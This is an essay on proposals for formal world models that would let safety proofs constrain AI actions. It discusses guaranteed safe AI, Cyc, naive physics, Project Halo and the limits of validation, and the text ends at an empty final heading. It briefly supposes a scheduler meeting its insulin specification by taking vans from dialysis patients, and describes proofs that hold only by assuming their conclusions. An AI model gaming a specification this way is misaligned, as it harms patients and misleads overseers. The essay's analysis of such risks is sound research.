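# Why no large-scale project to formalise the world has been attempted, and what one would need

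## What it would mean to formalise the world

A formal world model describes part of the world in a language with exact semantics, where every expression has one fixed meaning, as in algebra or a programming language. A machine can derive and check consequences from this description. Engineers routinely write such models for small, controlled settings, such as an aircraft's flight controller. Some AI safety researchers want them on a far larger scale because they hope to prove, before an AI system acts, that its actions will not cause a given kind of harm. Such a proof requires a description of what the actions affect, which for a capable AI agent could include hospitals, power grids, markets and households.

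Nobody has organised the writing of such models on the scale of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA. Whether that claim is true depends on how such a project is defined. A world-formalisation project is an organised, funded effort to build formal world models across many physical and social domains, to a standard that safety proofs can rest on. This definition excludes encyclopaedias and the scientific literature, which lack exact semantics, and models of a single aircraft or chip, which cover too few domains however rigorous they are. It also excludes Cyc and other attempts to write down everyday knowledge in logic, because their makers wanted to give programs common sense, not to support safety proofs. Finally, it excludes the scattered work of academics who formalise a piece of chemistry between other duties, because that work has no dedicated money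 or staff.

David Dalrymple, better known online as "davidad", has come closest to proposing a project to formalise the world. Kolly and Segerie, who wrote up his plan after long discussions with him, describe a model of the world from quantum chemistry upwards, which language models would draft and humans would check line by line. They call it "one of the most ambitious scientific projects in human history", and report that he believes it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Dalrymple's original post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, also proposed a version-control system to track edits to each part of the model and who had reviewed it. These are plans, though, and Safeguarded AI, the British programme that grew out of them, later narrowed its aim.

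### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such a model in a scheme with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Outsiders can audit the result.

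Ordinary software verification can often do without the first component. If the property concerns only inputs and outputs, such as whether a function returns a sorted list, nothing outside the program matters. Harm is a consequence of the output, so a specification about harm needs a model of the output's consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification. Where it cannot be exact, they want it to allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

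A proof "relative to the world model" deduces its conclusions from premises that the model supplies. Jobst Heitzig, who works on formal models of this kind, wrote in the 2024 mailing-list thread *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* that one can only ever prove things about a formal model, never about the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are much more confident. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set provable limits on what an AI does, and that this is the only way to guarantee control of a very capable one.

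### A small example: insulin by van

Suppose an AI system schedules deliveries of insulin to patients at home. The *Safeguarded AI* page of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists supply chain management among the areas where the programme may demonstrate its tools. The system's output is a schedule. The specification is that no patient goes without insulin or, more exactly, that for every patient and every day in the planning period, the patient has at least as many usable doses at home as they need that day.

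Suppose a van is scheduled to visit each patient every 7 days, and the driver tops up the patient's stock to 27 doses. Suppose also that no patient needs more than 3 doses a day and no delivery comes more than 2 days late. The longest gap between deliveries is then 9 days, which happens when one arrives on time and the next is 2 days late. In 9 days the patient needs at most 9 × 3 = 27 doses, so the stock never falls short. This argument is a complete proof that a machine can check in an instant.

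The whole difficulty is whether the theorem's premises are true. If snow holds up the van for 3 days, the gap between deliveries is 10 days, and a patient on 3 doses a day has none left on the tenth day. The theorem is still true, but its premise about deliveries is false.

To justify those premises, somebody has to write down a good deal about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a template in their example of a self-driving car, whose world model covers the car's own components, the agents and objects around it, surroundings such as the weather, and people with their preferences. For insulin, the equivalent looks roughly like this:

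- Vehicles: how many vans are in service, how often they break down, how long repairs take, which roads close in winter. "At most 2 days late" either follows from all this or is a guess.
- Temperature: insulin spoils when it freezes or gets too warm, so "usable" needs a model of how fast a cool box heats up in August with the door open, and of how far the thermometer can be off.
- Demand: what each patient needs, how a prescription changes after an illness, and who counts as a patient. Someone whose doctor diagnoses diabetes on Tuesday is not on Monday's list.
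- Contracts: what the supplier owes the depot and by when, which clauses excuse a late shipment, what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt.
- Human behaviour: drivers fall ill, strike, or leave the parcel with the wrong neighbour; patients travel, miscount, or unplug the fridge. Some will hoard doses once they stop trusting the schedule.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues against formalising the physics first and adding the people later, on the ground that the unforeseen consequences of AI actions fall on the human social world as much as on the physical one.

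Nobody can predict exactly what a driver will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using what computer scientists call nondeterminism. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. A modeller then needs to know only that a patient will answer the door by the second attempt, not exactly when. The difficulty is choosing the set. If it is too small, real people will do things it leaves out, but if it is large enough to include a month-long strike, no schedule will meet the specification.

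The guarantee can also quantify doubt about the model. If there is reason to think the model is wrong on any given day with probability at most ε, then confidence in a plan that is provably safe over n days should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 97% for a month and 69% for a year. The proof does not provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it by observing vans.

The same paper also notes that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. A competent team could write an insulin model for one city without formalising the world, so the case for a large project has to rest on reuse and breadth. A model of cool boxes would also work for vaccines, and a model of supply contracts would also work for food. Breadth matters because a scheduler could meet its insulin target by taking vans away from dialysis patients.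 This would satisfy the specification, and a model built only for insulin would not show the harm.

### Which descriptions support a proof

People use "world model" for several quite different things, and only some of them can play the part that the scheme requires.

| Kind of description | In the insulin case | Support for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology: an explicit list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them | A van is a vehicle; a dose belongs to a batch | None alone. It fixes the vocabulary but not what happens next |
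| Knowledge base: a stored collection of statements that a program can query or reason over | Van 12 is at the depot; batch 40 expires in May | Partial. Deductions work if the logic is exact, but rules for change over time are often missing |
| Numerical simulator: a program that computes how a situation develops | One run plays out one possible month of deliveries | Evidence about the runs somebody made. A proof needs a further argument about all the others |
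| Learned world model: a neural network that predicts what happens next | A network trained on past delivery records | None as it stands, unless somebody can bound its errors |
| Formal world model | Explicit rules for stock, delay and spoilage, with stated bounds | Yes, relative to those rules |

The boundaries between the rows are blurry. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Level 3 covers probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of physical law, which means roughly that the model allows everything that physics allows. Level 5 uses no model and requires safety in every possible world, which no delivery schedule could achieve. One system can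 mix levels, so the cool box might be modelled at Level 4 and the drivers at a lower level.

Learned models are an attractive shortcut because they need data and computing power but no hand-written rules. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, drew on 163 works and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. In the insulin scheduler, for example, a network could be right about 999 routes in 1,000 but wrongly predict that the other is very cheap, and a system searching for cheap routes would find that one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which an agent refines a predictive network while building a symbolic abstraction of it that formal tools can analyse. If that succeeds, the last two rows of the table will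 start to merge.

### What a machine can check

Verification, in the strict sense, is checking that a system meets its specification relative to a given model. There are good tools for this. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small program checks. Only the checker has to be trusted, not whoever found the proof, so it matters that the checker is small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for Metamath, another such system, that is 300 lines of Python. Proofs are collected in formal libraries, which are shared, maintained collections of machine-checked definitions and results that others can build on. By 2023, Lean users had over 100,000 checked theorems, mostly in mathematics. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered critics by pointing to a group that is formalising chemical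 physics in Lean, and said that many engineering disciplines were doing the same with their basic models.

Writing all this by hand is slow, so many people hope to use autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates informal text into a formal language. A proof assistant will reject a faulty deduction in the result, but it can't check whether a definition matches the intended meaning. For example, it will accept a well-formed definition of "late" that doesn't account for public holidays.

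Validation is meant to catch that by checking, through observation and experiment, that the model fits the world. For the insulin service, this means putting thermometers in the cool boxes and comparing a winter's delivery records with the two-day bound. Validation also continues after launch. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold and hands control to a backup when they fail. For the insulin service, the backup might be a human dispatcher with a budget for taxis.

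Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured how much the results of the two kinds of checking can differ. They gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each, with its players, states, actions, probabilities and observations. Each language model made three attempts per game, which produced 135 formal models. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit that checked whether the model ran, whether its probabilities summed to one and whether its states were reachable. Of those 134, 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' reference model. Average agreement with the reference was 0.366 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, and the main error was adding structure that the reference did not contain.

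Some of the 106 mismatches may be defensible, because the comparison counts a mismatch even when a model merely splits one state into two. But these games had known rules and a reference model to compare against, and nobody has such a model for a health service.

### Two explanations for the absence

One explanation is that a shared formal description of the world would be worth many times its cost, but institutions have failed to supply it. On this view, the work earns academics little credit, no single user will pay for what everyone would share, and ordinary grants are too short and too small. Dalrymple takes this position in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for ARIA. He expects that robust, human-auditable models of the relevant physical and social phenomena will eventually be possible, and concludes that "we should begin developing such world models today". He also notes that fewer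 than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mention proof or similar formal methods. He takes that as a sign of neglect, but the figure would be just as low if researchers had considered the approach and judged it not worth pursuing.

The other explanation is that there was good reason not to try. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone must still convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. Another, with years of practice in quantum chemistry, wrote that simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube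 one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores. A later reviewer in the same thread regretted that no public prototype had appeared in two years, not even one of a video game, although someone replied that ARIA had since called for game-sized prototypes.

If institutions failed, we should be able to identify users who need shared models and cannot get them, and comparable projects should have found money once somebody organised them. If holding back was sound, the attempts that did go ahead should have run into technical trouble despite having money and staff, and likely users should be content with small models made for one job. The answer may also differ by domain, with formalisation worthwhile for cool boxes but not for drivers. It may change over time too, since holding back could have been right when people had to write every line by hand but wrong once machines write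 most of them.

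## Cyc and other attempts to write down everyday knowledge in logic

Cyc is the obvious objection to the claim that nobody has tried to formalise the world. For about forty years, a paid staff in Texas wrote everyday facts about eating, driving, shopping and dying into a single logical system. Its makers had another purpose, but that is a weak reason to exclude it, because their purpose would hardly matter if Cyc's rules could serve as premises for a safety proof. The same applies to two other efforts, one that never got far beyond a proposal and one that covered 70 pages of chemistry.

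### Hayes and the physics everybody knows

In 1979, before Cyc began, the British AI researcher Patrick Hayes published "The Naive Physics Manifesto". AI research at the time relied on toy problems, such as stacking blocks on a table. Hayes wanted researchers to write down in logic most of what ordinary people know about the physical world: objects, shapes, movement, time, solids and liquids. He expected the concepts to form clusters, with many axioms connecting concepts within a cluster and fewer connecting different clusters. The result would be far larger than any formalisation at the time, so he suggested a committee whose members would each take a cluster.

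Hayes thought the field's habits kept anyone from formalising everyday knowledge on a large scale. AI researchers expected a paper to come with a working program, and someone with half a theory of liquids has nothing to demonstrate. He wanted researchers to put off programs until the theory was in good shape.

His 1985 sequel, "The Second Naive Physics Manifesto", argued that the theory had to be large for its words to have definite meanings. Suppose a small theory has only two axioms about "above": nothing is above itself, and if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Both axioms are also true of "heavier than", so the theory doesn't determine which relation "above" means. Further axioms about falling, supporting and pouring would rule out the wrong readings one by one.

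Hayes worked out the liquids cluster himself. He distinguished liquid in bulk from drops and mist, still liquid from moving liquid, and liquid that rests on something from liquid that falls. But he judged success by how well the theory matched what people believe, and some of those beliefs are false. A faithful naive physics would rule out the siphon, because most people find it absurd that water could climb a tube unaided. Such a theory may suit a robot that has to talk with people about spilled milk, but it would mislead an engineer who has to prove that a chemical tank cannot drain itself.

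No project followed on the scale Hayes wanted. Later researchers mostly worked on "microworlds", formal theories that each cover a small range of phenomena. Ernest Davis of New York University, for example, helped write one that supports simple deductions about carrying and pouring liquids, even when the exact shape of the container is unknown.

Drew McDermott of Yale spent years on the programme before turning against it in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). Hayes planned to write the knowledge down first and work out the program that would use it later. McDermott replied that this works only if using the knowledge means deducing things from it, because logic then determines what follows from the axioms, and their author can judge them without running anything. But most everyday reasoning is not deduction. When a doctor infers a probable cause from symptoms, her premises do not guarantee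 the conclusion.

McDermott considered the available repairs, including logics that allow for exceptions, and rejected them all. He and Steve Hanks had recently found a case that those logics could not handle. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The logics did not support the conclusion that the man dies, because they equally allowed that the gun had somehow become unloaded during the wait. Hayes answered in the same journal with "A Critique of Pure Treason".

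The criticism is a bigger problem for Hayes's work than for safety proofs, because a proof that no patient runs out of insulin is a deduction. It does apply to the proof's premises, such as the assumption that no delivery is more than two days late, which nobody can deduce.

### Cyc as its builders planned it

Douglas Lenat was less troubled by such objections. At Stanford he had written programs that made discoveries in mathematics but then stopped finding new ones, and he concluded that they lacked the background knowledge that lets people continue. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American technology companies had set up in response to a Japanese government programme in advanced computing. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success". They saw no alternative, because programs could not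 learn by reading until they had common sense, and could not pick up common sense by reading. People would have to type in the first million rules.

The plan published in 1985 was to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988, one of each kind the team had identified, and 30,000 by 1993, by copying and editing the earlier ones. A typical article was one paragraph long and took about one person-day to encode. The total came to roughly 150 person-years, which seemed manageable for a staff of 20.

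The team soon decided that encyclopaedias were the wrong source, because they leave out whatever every reader already knows. To interpret two sentences saying that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened, a program needs information about death, war and the odd respect enemies can have for each other. So the staff wrote down this missing knowledge. One of Lenat's examples is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

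Getting even a simple event into logic took some thought. The obvious way to write "the depot sent Mrs Khan insulin" is as a relation with three slots, for sender, receiver and thing sent. Then somebody wants to add that it happened on Tuesday, or in a broken cool box, and there is no slot for either. Cyc's builders solved this by treating the event as an object in its own right, to which they could attach any number of statements. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, the delivery would look like this:

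- (isa Delivery7 Event)
- (sender Delivery7 Depot)
- (receiver Delivery7 MrsKhan)
- (objectSent Delivery7 InsulinBatch40)

Each statement, or assertion, also had to go into a context, which Cyc's staff called a microtheory. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is true where there is light and nobody is performing heart surgery. The assertion that you cannot see anything could go into a context for total darkness without contradicting the first. An assertion can move to another context if it carries along any assumptions that the two contexts do not share. Contexts let the staff encode a child's understanding of physics, or a story with vampires, beside ordinary facts. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

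Most assertions were true only by default. At first the staff gave each a number for its certainty, but dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and they ended up adjusting the fourth decimal place to make one rule override another. They dropped most of the numbers and had the program collect arguments for and against a conclusion and compare them.

By 1995, Lenat reported, a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms.

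### Who paid, and what they bought

MCC's member companies paid for the first ten years. As the consortium wound down, Lenat and his colleagues formed a company, Cycorp, in January 1995. It won its first substantial government contract in 1996, and by 2005 about half of its revenue came from US agencies and the rest from companies. Its customers included DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance programme that gave Cycorp $9.8 million in 2003 for a prototype database and software to spot calling patterns among suspected terrorists. Since 2016 all of its revenue has apparently come from commercial work.

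Few of Cyc's users publicly described what they got from it. The drug company Glaxo Wellcome seems to have used it to manage a thesaurus of chemical and medical terms. From 2004 to 2008 Cycorp ran a Terrorism Knowledge Base with over 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks, which analysts could query in restricted English. In an exercise about an attack on the Hoover Dam, Cyc generated a scenario in which al-Qaeda had trained 1,000 dolphins to carry explosives. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its own computer systems. By 2016 the knowledge base held some 15 million rules.

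The Cleveland Clinic's use of Cyc is the best documented. Doctors wanted to find patients for clinical studies, but the records were hard to search without a programmer. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. Cyc turned such a request into a formal query and was meant to show the reasoning behind each match. Doctors clicked on fragments that the program suggested instead of typing freely. Cyc was one part of a larger system whose database held 120 million simple statements.

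The case for a large shared model depends on reuse, and this project produced one of the few figures on it. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's application had needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions the program used in answering queries were already there. If that is right, decades of writing down general knowledge saved work on heart surgery. But the 95% figure is Cycorp's own, and it measures how often the program used old assertions, not whether the answers needed them. A former employee, writing anonymously, suspected that ordinary database tools could have delivered a large share of what Cycorp's customers received, and that specialists were often building single-purpose solutions inside Cyc with more effort than necessary.

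### Why outsiders could not build on it

Cycorp never released the full system. From about 2001 it gave away OpenCyc, a subset containing mostly the general vocabulary. Lenat planned to move the rest into the public version over time, expecting it to lag the full system by two to two and a half years. The last version of OpenCyc came out in 2012. By 2016 the documentation was available only through commercial accounts, and in 2017 Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, saying that people were mistaking it for the full system. A fuller version for researchers lasted until about 2019.

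OpenCyc lacked most of the rules, so it was little more than an ontology. Even people who had the research version struggled to use it because its contexts were so tangled. How Cyc chose among its inference programs remained a trade secret.

Davis and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours combining symbolic methods with neural networks, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private, so outsiders could not tell how good it was. A year later Davis wrote that the AI community regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure, and that anyone asked to name one interesting thing done with it would be largely at a loss.

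Some of this looks like an institutional failure that a public project could avoid. Cycorp had to sell what it built, so it had a commercial reason not to give Cyc away. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. But the need for revenue doesn't fully explain the secrecy, which also suited Lenat's temperament. He had not published the code of his earlier discovery programs either.

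### What it cost, and whether it failed

There are two sets of estimates for Cyc's labour, cost and size. The lower set, credited to Lenat and dated 2017, is 1,000 person-years, $120 million and 21 million assertions. Liu's critical history *Cyc*, which appeared online in 2025, gives 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions. Part of the difference arises because Liu's data run to 2022, five years later. Cycorp had between 50 and 200 employees, who would have added 250 to 1,000 person-years in that time, and only the top of that range would explain the whole difference in labour.

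The early spending is less certain. Cycorp puts it at $100 million for the first decade. Divided by Lenat's figure of a person-century of work, that is a million dollars per person-year, about ten times what the later totals imply. Another count puts spending by 2002 at only $60 million, $25 million of it from the military. The order of magnitude is reliable enough. Cyc took well over a thousand person-years and more than $100 million, so large-scale formalisation of everyday life has been funded.

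Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so. Lenat's own goals make that hard to dispute. In 1990 he expected Cyc to start learning by reading in 1995, and in 1995 he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2023, the year he died, staff were still checking each axiom by hand before adding it.

Others have judged Cyc more favourably, by different standards. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and called Cyc "a magnificent experiment". He concluded from it that logic alone is not enough, and admitted that he had never managed to use Cyc. Marcus, despite his earlier complaints, wrote a paper with Lenat in 2023 on what the builders of language models could learn from Cyc, particularly about reasoning in explicit steps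 that people can inspect.

Lenat gives an example of why such steps matter in *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence Is Not Enough*. He asked Google how tall the US president was when Donald Trump was born, got 37 million hits, and found no answer in those he read. A program with the right facts has to find Trump's birth date, then the president on that date, then that president's height. Language models have since become good at questions like this without anyone writing the facts down in logic. This removes much of the original reason for building Cyc, but it does not supply premises for a proof.

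Cyc is mixed evidence on why nobody has formalised the world. It had money, staff and forty years, and did not depend on academic credit, yet it fell far short of what Lenat promised. Its customers paid for help with particular databases and never for the project as a whole. This fits the view that it was sensible not to attempt such a project. But a private company kept the results to itself, so Cyc is weak evidence of what an open project with the same money would have achieved.

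### Seventy pages of chemistry

Project Halo was tiny by comparison, but its organisers did test the result. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about much of science. For a six-month pilot, it hired three teams, led by Cycorp, SRI International (an American research institute) and Ontoprise (a German company). Each had to formalise the same 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a course that can earn American pupils university credit. The pages covered quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and acids and bases.

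The teams handed over their systems before they saw the exam. Its questions were new, and some required a written answer. Engineers translated the questions from English into each system's formal language, so the exam tested chemistry and reasoning but not the ability to read English. Chemists then marked the answers and, separately, the explanations the systems produced.

Vulcan announced the results in 2003, and a full report appeared in 2004. All three systems came close to the median human score. The best reached the equivalent of a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, a score some universities accept for credit. Cycorp had by far the largest store of general knowledge, but its system did not come first. This is some evidence against the value of reuse, at least for a subject whose textbook supplies most of what a student needs.

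Halo showed that a small team can turn a well-organised textbook into a system that answers unseen questions, and that three different approaches get roughly similar results. But a pupil who scores a 3 gets many questions wrong. The syllabus also simplifies the chemistry so that pupils can do the calculations. A system could get full marks by applying those simplifications and still wrongly predict what happens in a real tank.

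### Could any of it support a safety proof?

| | Organised and funded | Domains | Exact semantics | Standard its makers applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes's naive physics | No | Everyday physics | Yes, for the parts he wrote | Agreement with what people believe |
| Cyc | Yes, for about 40 years | Physical and social, very broad | Only in part | Usually true, in the judgement of the staff |
| Project Halo | Yes, for six months | Part of one school subject | Largely | Marks in an exam |

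Cyc is the only one of the three that meets the definition's requirements for money and breadth, so whether it counts depends on the last two columns. Suppose its knowledge base contained the rule that deliveries arrive at most two days late. As a default, the rule would mean that deliveries normally arrive within that limit. A safety proof needs the limit to hold on every day of the planning period, including any day with a snowstorm, so it cannot rely on a rule with unlisted exceptions.

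The way Cyc searched for arguments makes this worse. Lenat explains that the team gave up completeness, the guarantee that a program will find every conclusion that follows from its rules, for a richer language and faster answers. In strict logic, an incomplete search misses some proofs, but those it finds are still valid. But a conclusion drawn from defaults stands only until the program finds a better argument against it. Cyc might therefore report that the patient will have enough insulin because it stopped searching before it reached the rule about snow.

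Relying on Cyc's answers would also mean trusting more than 1,100 specialised inference programs, whereas a proof assistant has one small checker. The most general of these programs, the closest thing Cyc had to a plain theorem prover, was so slow that the staff switched it off in 2010. Cyc could show the reasoning behind its answers, and a separate checker could in principle verify the strict steps, but not those that depend on the absence of a counterargument.

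Cyc's language did allow rules without exceptions, so Cycorp could have replaced "normally at most two days late" with a firm bound, but its staff would have had to find out what the bound was. They could check a statement about peanut butter against their own common sense, as they did with nearly everything. Finding out how late vans can run in winter requires several years of records, and the answer will differ between depots.

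## No agreed finish line and no cheap test of correctness

Before paying for a large project, a funder needs to know what the team will deliver, how to measure progress, and what test the finished product must pass. The planners of the Human Genome Project could offer all three, partly because a genome has a definite length. The planners of a world-formalisation project would struggle to provide each one, even with plenty of money and willing staff.

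### How much detail is enough

Even a cool box has no single complete model, because the detail a model needs depends on its use. One temperature for the whole box may be enough to show that insulin stays cool on a two-hour round. Showing that no vial freezes against an ice pack requires the temperature at every point in the box. If a doctor suspects a batch has lost its strength, the model needs to include the chemistry of how insulin breaks down. Using the most detailed model for everything would make simple proofs needlessly hard.

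Physicists face the same choice even where the theory is settled. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives the example of electromagnetism, which has several mathematical descriptions, each making some results easy to state and others awkward. Narrow starting assumptions limit who can use a result, while very general ones can long delay the first useful calculation. Physlib, a shared physics library for the proof assistant Lean, therefore lets contributors start from different assumptions and prove the connections later. This is a sensible way to run a library, but it doesn't give funders a definition of when the formalisation of physics is complete.

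Attackers make the problem worse because they can exploit whatever the model leaves out. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of proposed projects, Omohundro points to Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Certain patterns of access to one row of memory flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if the chip's digital logic is correct. He thinks a full solution probably needs a model of the chip's electromagnetism and materials. Similarly, an engineer's model of a steel beam fails if somebody has tampered with the steel at the mill.

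### Counting without a total

A team can't work out what percentage of its project is complete without knowing the total amount of work. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contained 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems in September 2026, but nobody can say what share of mathematics that is. Cyc's staff counted assertions for decades but couldn't say how many were needed for common sense.

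Judging or funding a project by raw counts, such as the number of axioms, also rewards bulk, which AI has made easy to produce. One project generated 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that the rush to formalise as much as possible creates huge repositories that almost no human has checked.

A smaller project can have a fixed list of things to formalise. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) formalises most of the exercises and theorems in a standard textbook on quantum computation, which came to 479 numbered items and 1,019 separate statements to prove. The paper can report coverage chapter by chapter because the textbook's contents were already fixed. Nobody has decided what a formalisation of hospitals and roads should include.

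### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof assistant can check quickly, impartially and at low cost whether a proof establishes a formal statement, which makes it appealing as an acceptance test. However, as Krippendorf and colleagues stress, it cannot check whether that statement expresses what people meant or whether its assumptions fit the system in question.

Yin and colleagues show that Lean can accept a proof that assumes its own conclusion. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that a particle starting from rest, with constant acceleration a, travels a distance of ½at² in time t. A formaliser can define "distance travelled" as ½at² and then prove that the distance travelled equals ½at². A faithful version would describe the particle's position as a function of time whose second derivative is a, with position and speed both zero at the start, and derive the formula from that. Yin and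 colleagues conclude that a proof assistant cannot check the step from a physical object to its mathematical description "even in principle".

The same trick would work for insulin deliveries. A contractor could define a delivery's lateness as its actual delay or two days, whichever is smaller, and then prove that no delivery is ever more than two days late. Changing the order of a few words can also make a promise empty. "There is a limit that no delivery's delay exceeds" is a useful promise, but "for every delivery there is a limit that its delay does not exceed" is true however late the deliveries are. Yin and colleagues found this mistake in another quantum benchmark, where it made a theorem about shrinking errors trivially true.

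AI may make such faults more common. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) notes that the characteristic mistake in AI-written physics is an invented assumption rather than an algebra error. In the insulin model, such an assumption could be a two-day limit that nobody promised.

Several easier checks help with definitions. Physics formalisers often require a new definition to come with proofs of its known properties and special cases, much as programmers write small tests for a new function. Reuse also helps, because many errors in a shared definition or result would show up elsewhere. In the full library behind AxQM, 84% of the definitions and results that the median textbook item needs are also used by at least one other item.

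Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes measuring a program's specification by its soundness, which is whether it accepts correct behaviour, and its completeness, which is whether it rejects incorrect behaviour. A tester estimates completeness by corrupting correct examples and counting how many the specification then rejects. Expert reviewers had rated one specification, for finding the common elements of two lists, as "strong", but the automated test found that an empty list always satisfied it. Even so, Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Checking machine-written specifications usually requires costly human review, so *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) offers a way to filter them automatically.

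All of these methods compare a formal text with what somebody meant by it, and none checks the text against the world. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which models how groups of agents coordinate, is a rare example of a social theory that has been tested both formally and against data. Lean confirmed the algebraic properties of its central formula, but exploratory data did not support parts of the formula as a description of the outcome being studied.

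### Validation is slow, and it expires

Suppose a funder wants evidence that the two-day limit fails on no more than one day in 1,000. If it failed exactly that often and days were independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n days would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% after about 3,000 days. One depot would therefore need more than eight years without a failure to give 95% confidence. Eight depots could collect the same number of days in about a year, but a snowstorm can delay all of them at once, so their records provide less evidence than eight independent sets would. This covers only one assumption in one model, and every important assumption needs its own evidence, so validation is a large part of the project's cost.

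By the end of those eight years, much of the model would be out of date. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between a model and the real conditions of use the "model gap". They argue that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed, and they recommend keeping important assumptions explicit, monitored and versioned. They are writing about software, where a driver update can take away memory that a program relied on.

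Parts of the insulin model would go out of date at different speeds. A cool box of the same design will warm up next year much as it does now, but a supply contract lasts only until someone renegotiates it. People may also change their behaviour because of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that motorists might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make an earlier safety record misleading. Patients who come to trust the insulin schedule might likewise stop keeping spare doses. A funder could treat a model of cool boxes as finished, but a model of patients would need updating for as long as anyone relied on it.

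### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that obstacles of this kind rule out strong guarantees about AI in the physical world for the near future. He was disputing Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that such guarantees would soon be feasible, as well as the broader proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. He first argued that a proof that a drone cannot hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, some would already exist.

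His central argument was Heitzig's point that proofs apply only to formal models. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in its landing software would not make the software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

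Dickson then argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He thought that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He considered misinformation even harder to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in any speech or email, so the modeller would not know whose mind to model, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

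A perfect model would also need data about the present state of the world. Google researchers spent several years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson did not expect AI to help in time, because human-level systems would only add more expert hours to problems that experts had already spent millions of hours on.

His last objection is that a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser must still check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no back door. This would take intensive and continuing inspection, which a company selling access to a chatbot over the internet is unlikely to allow.

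### Bounds instead of predictions

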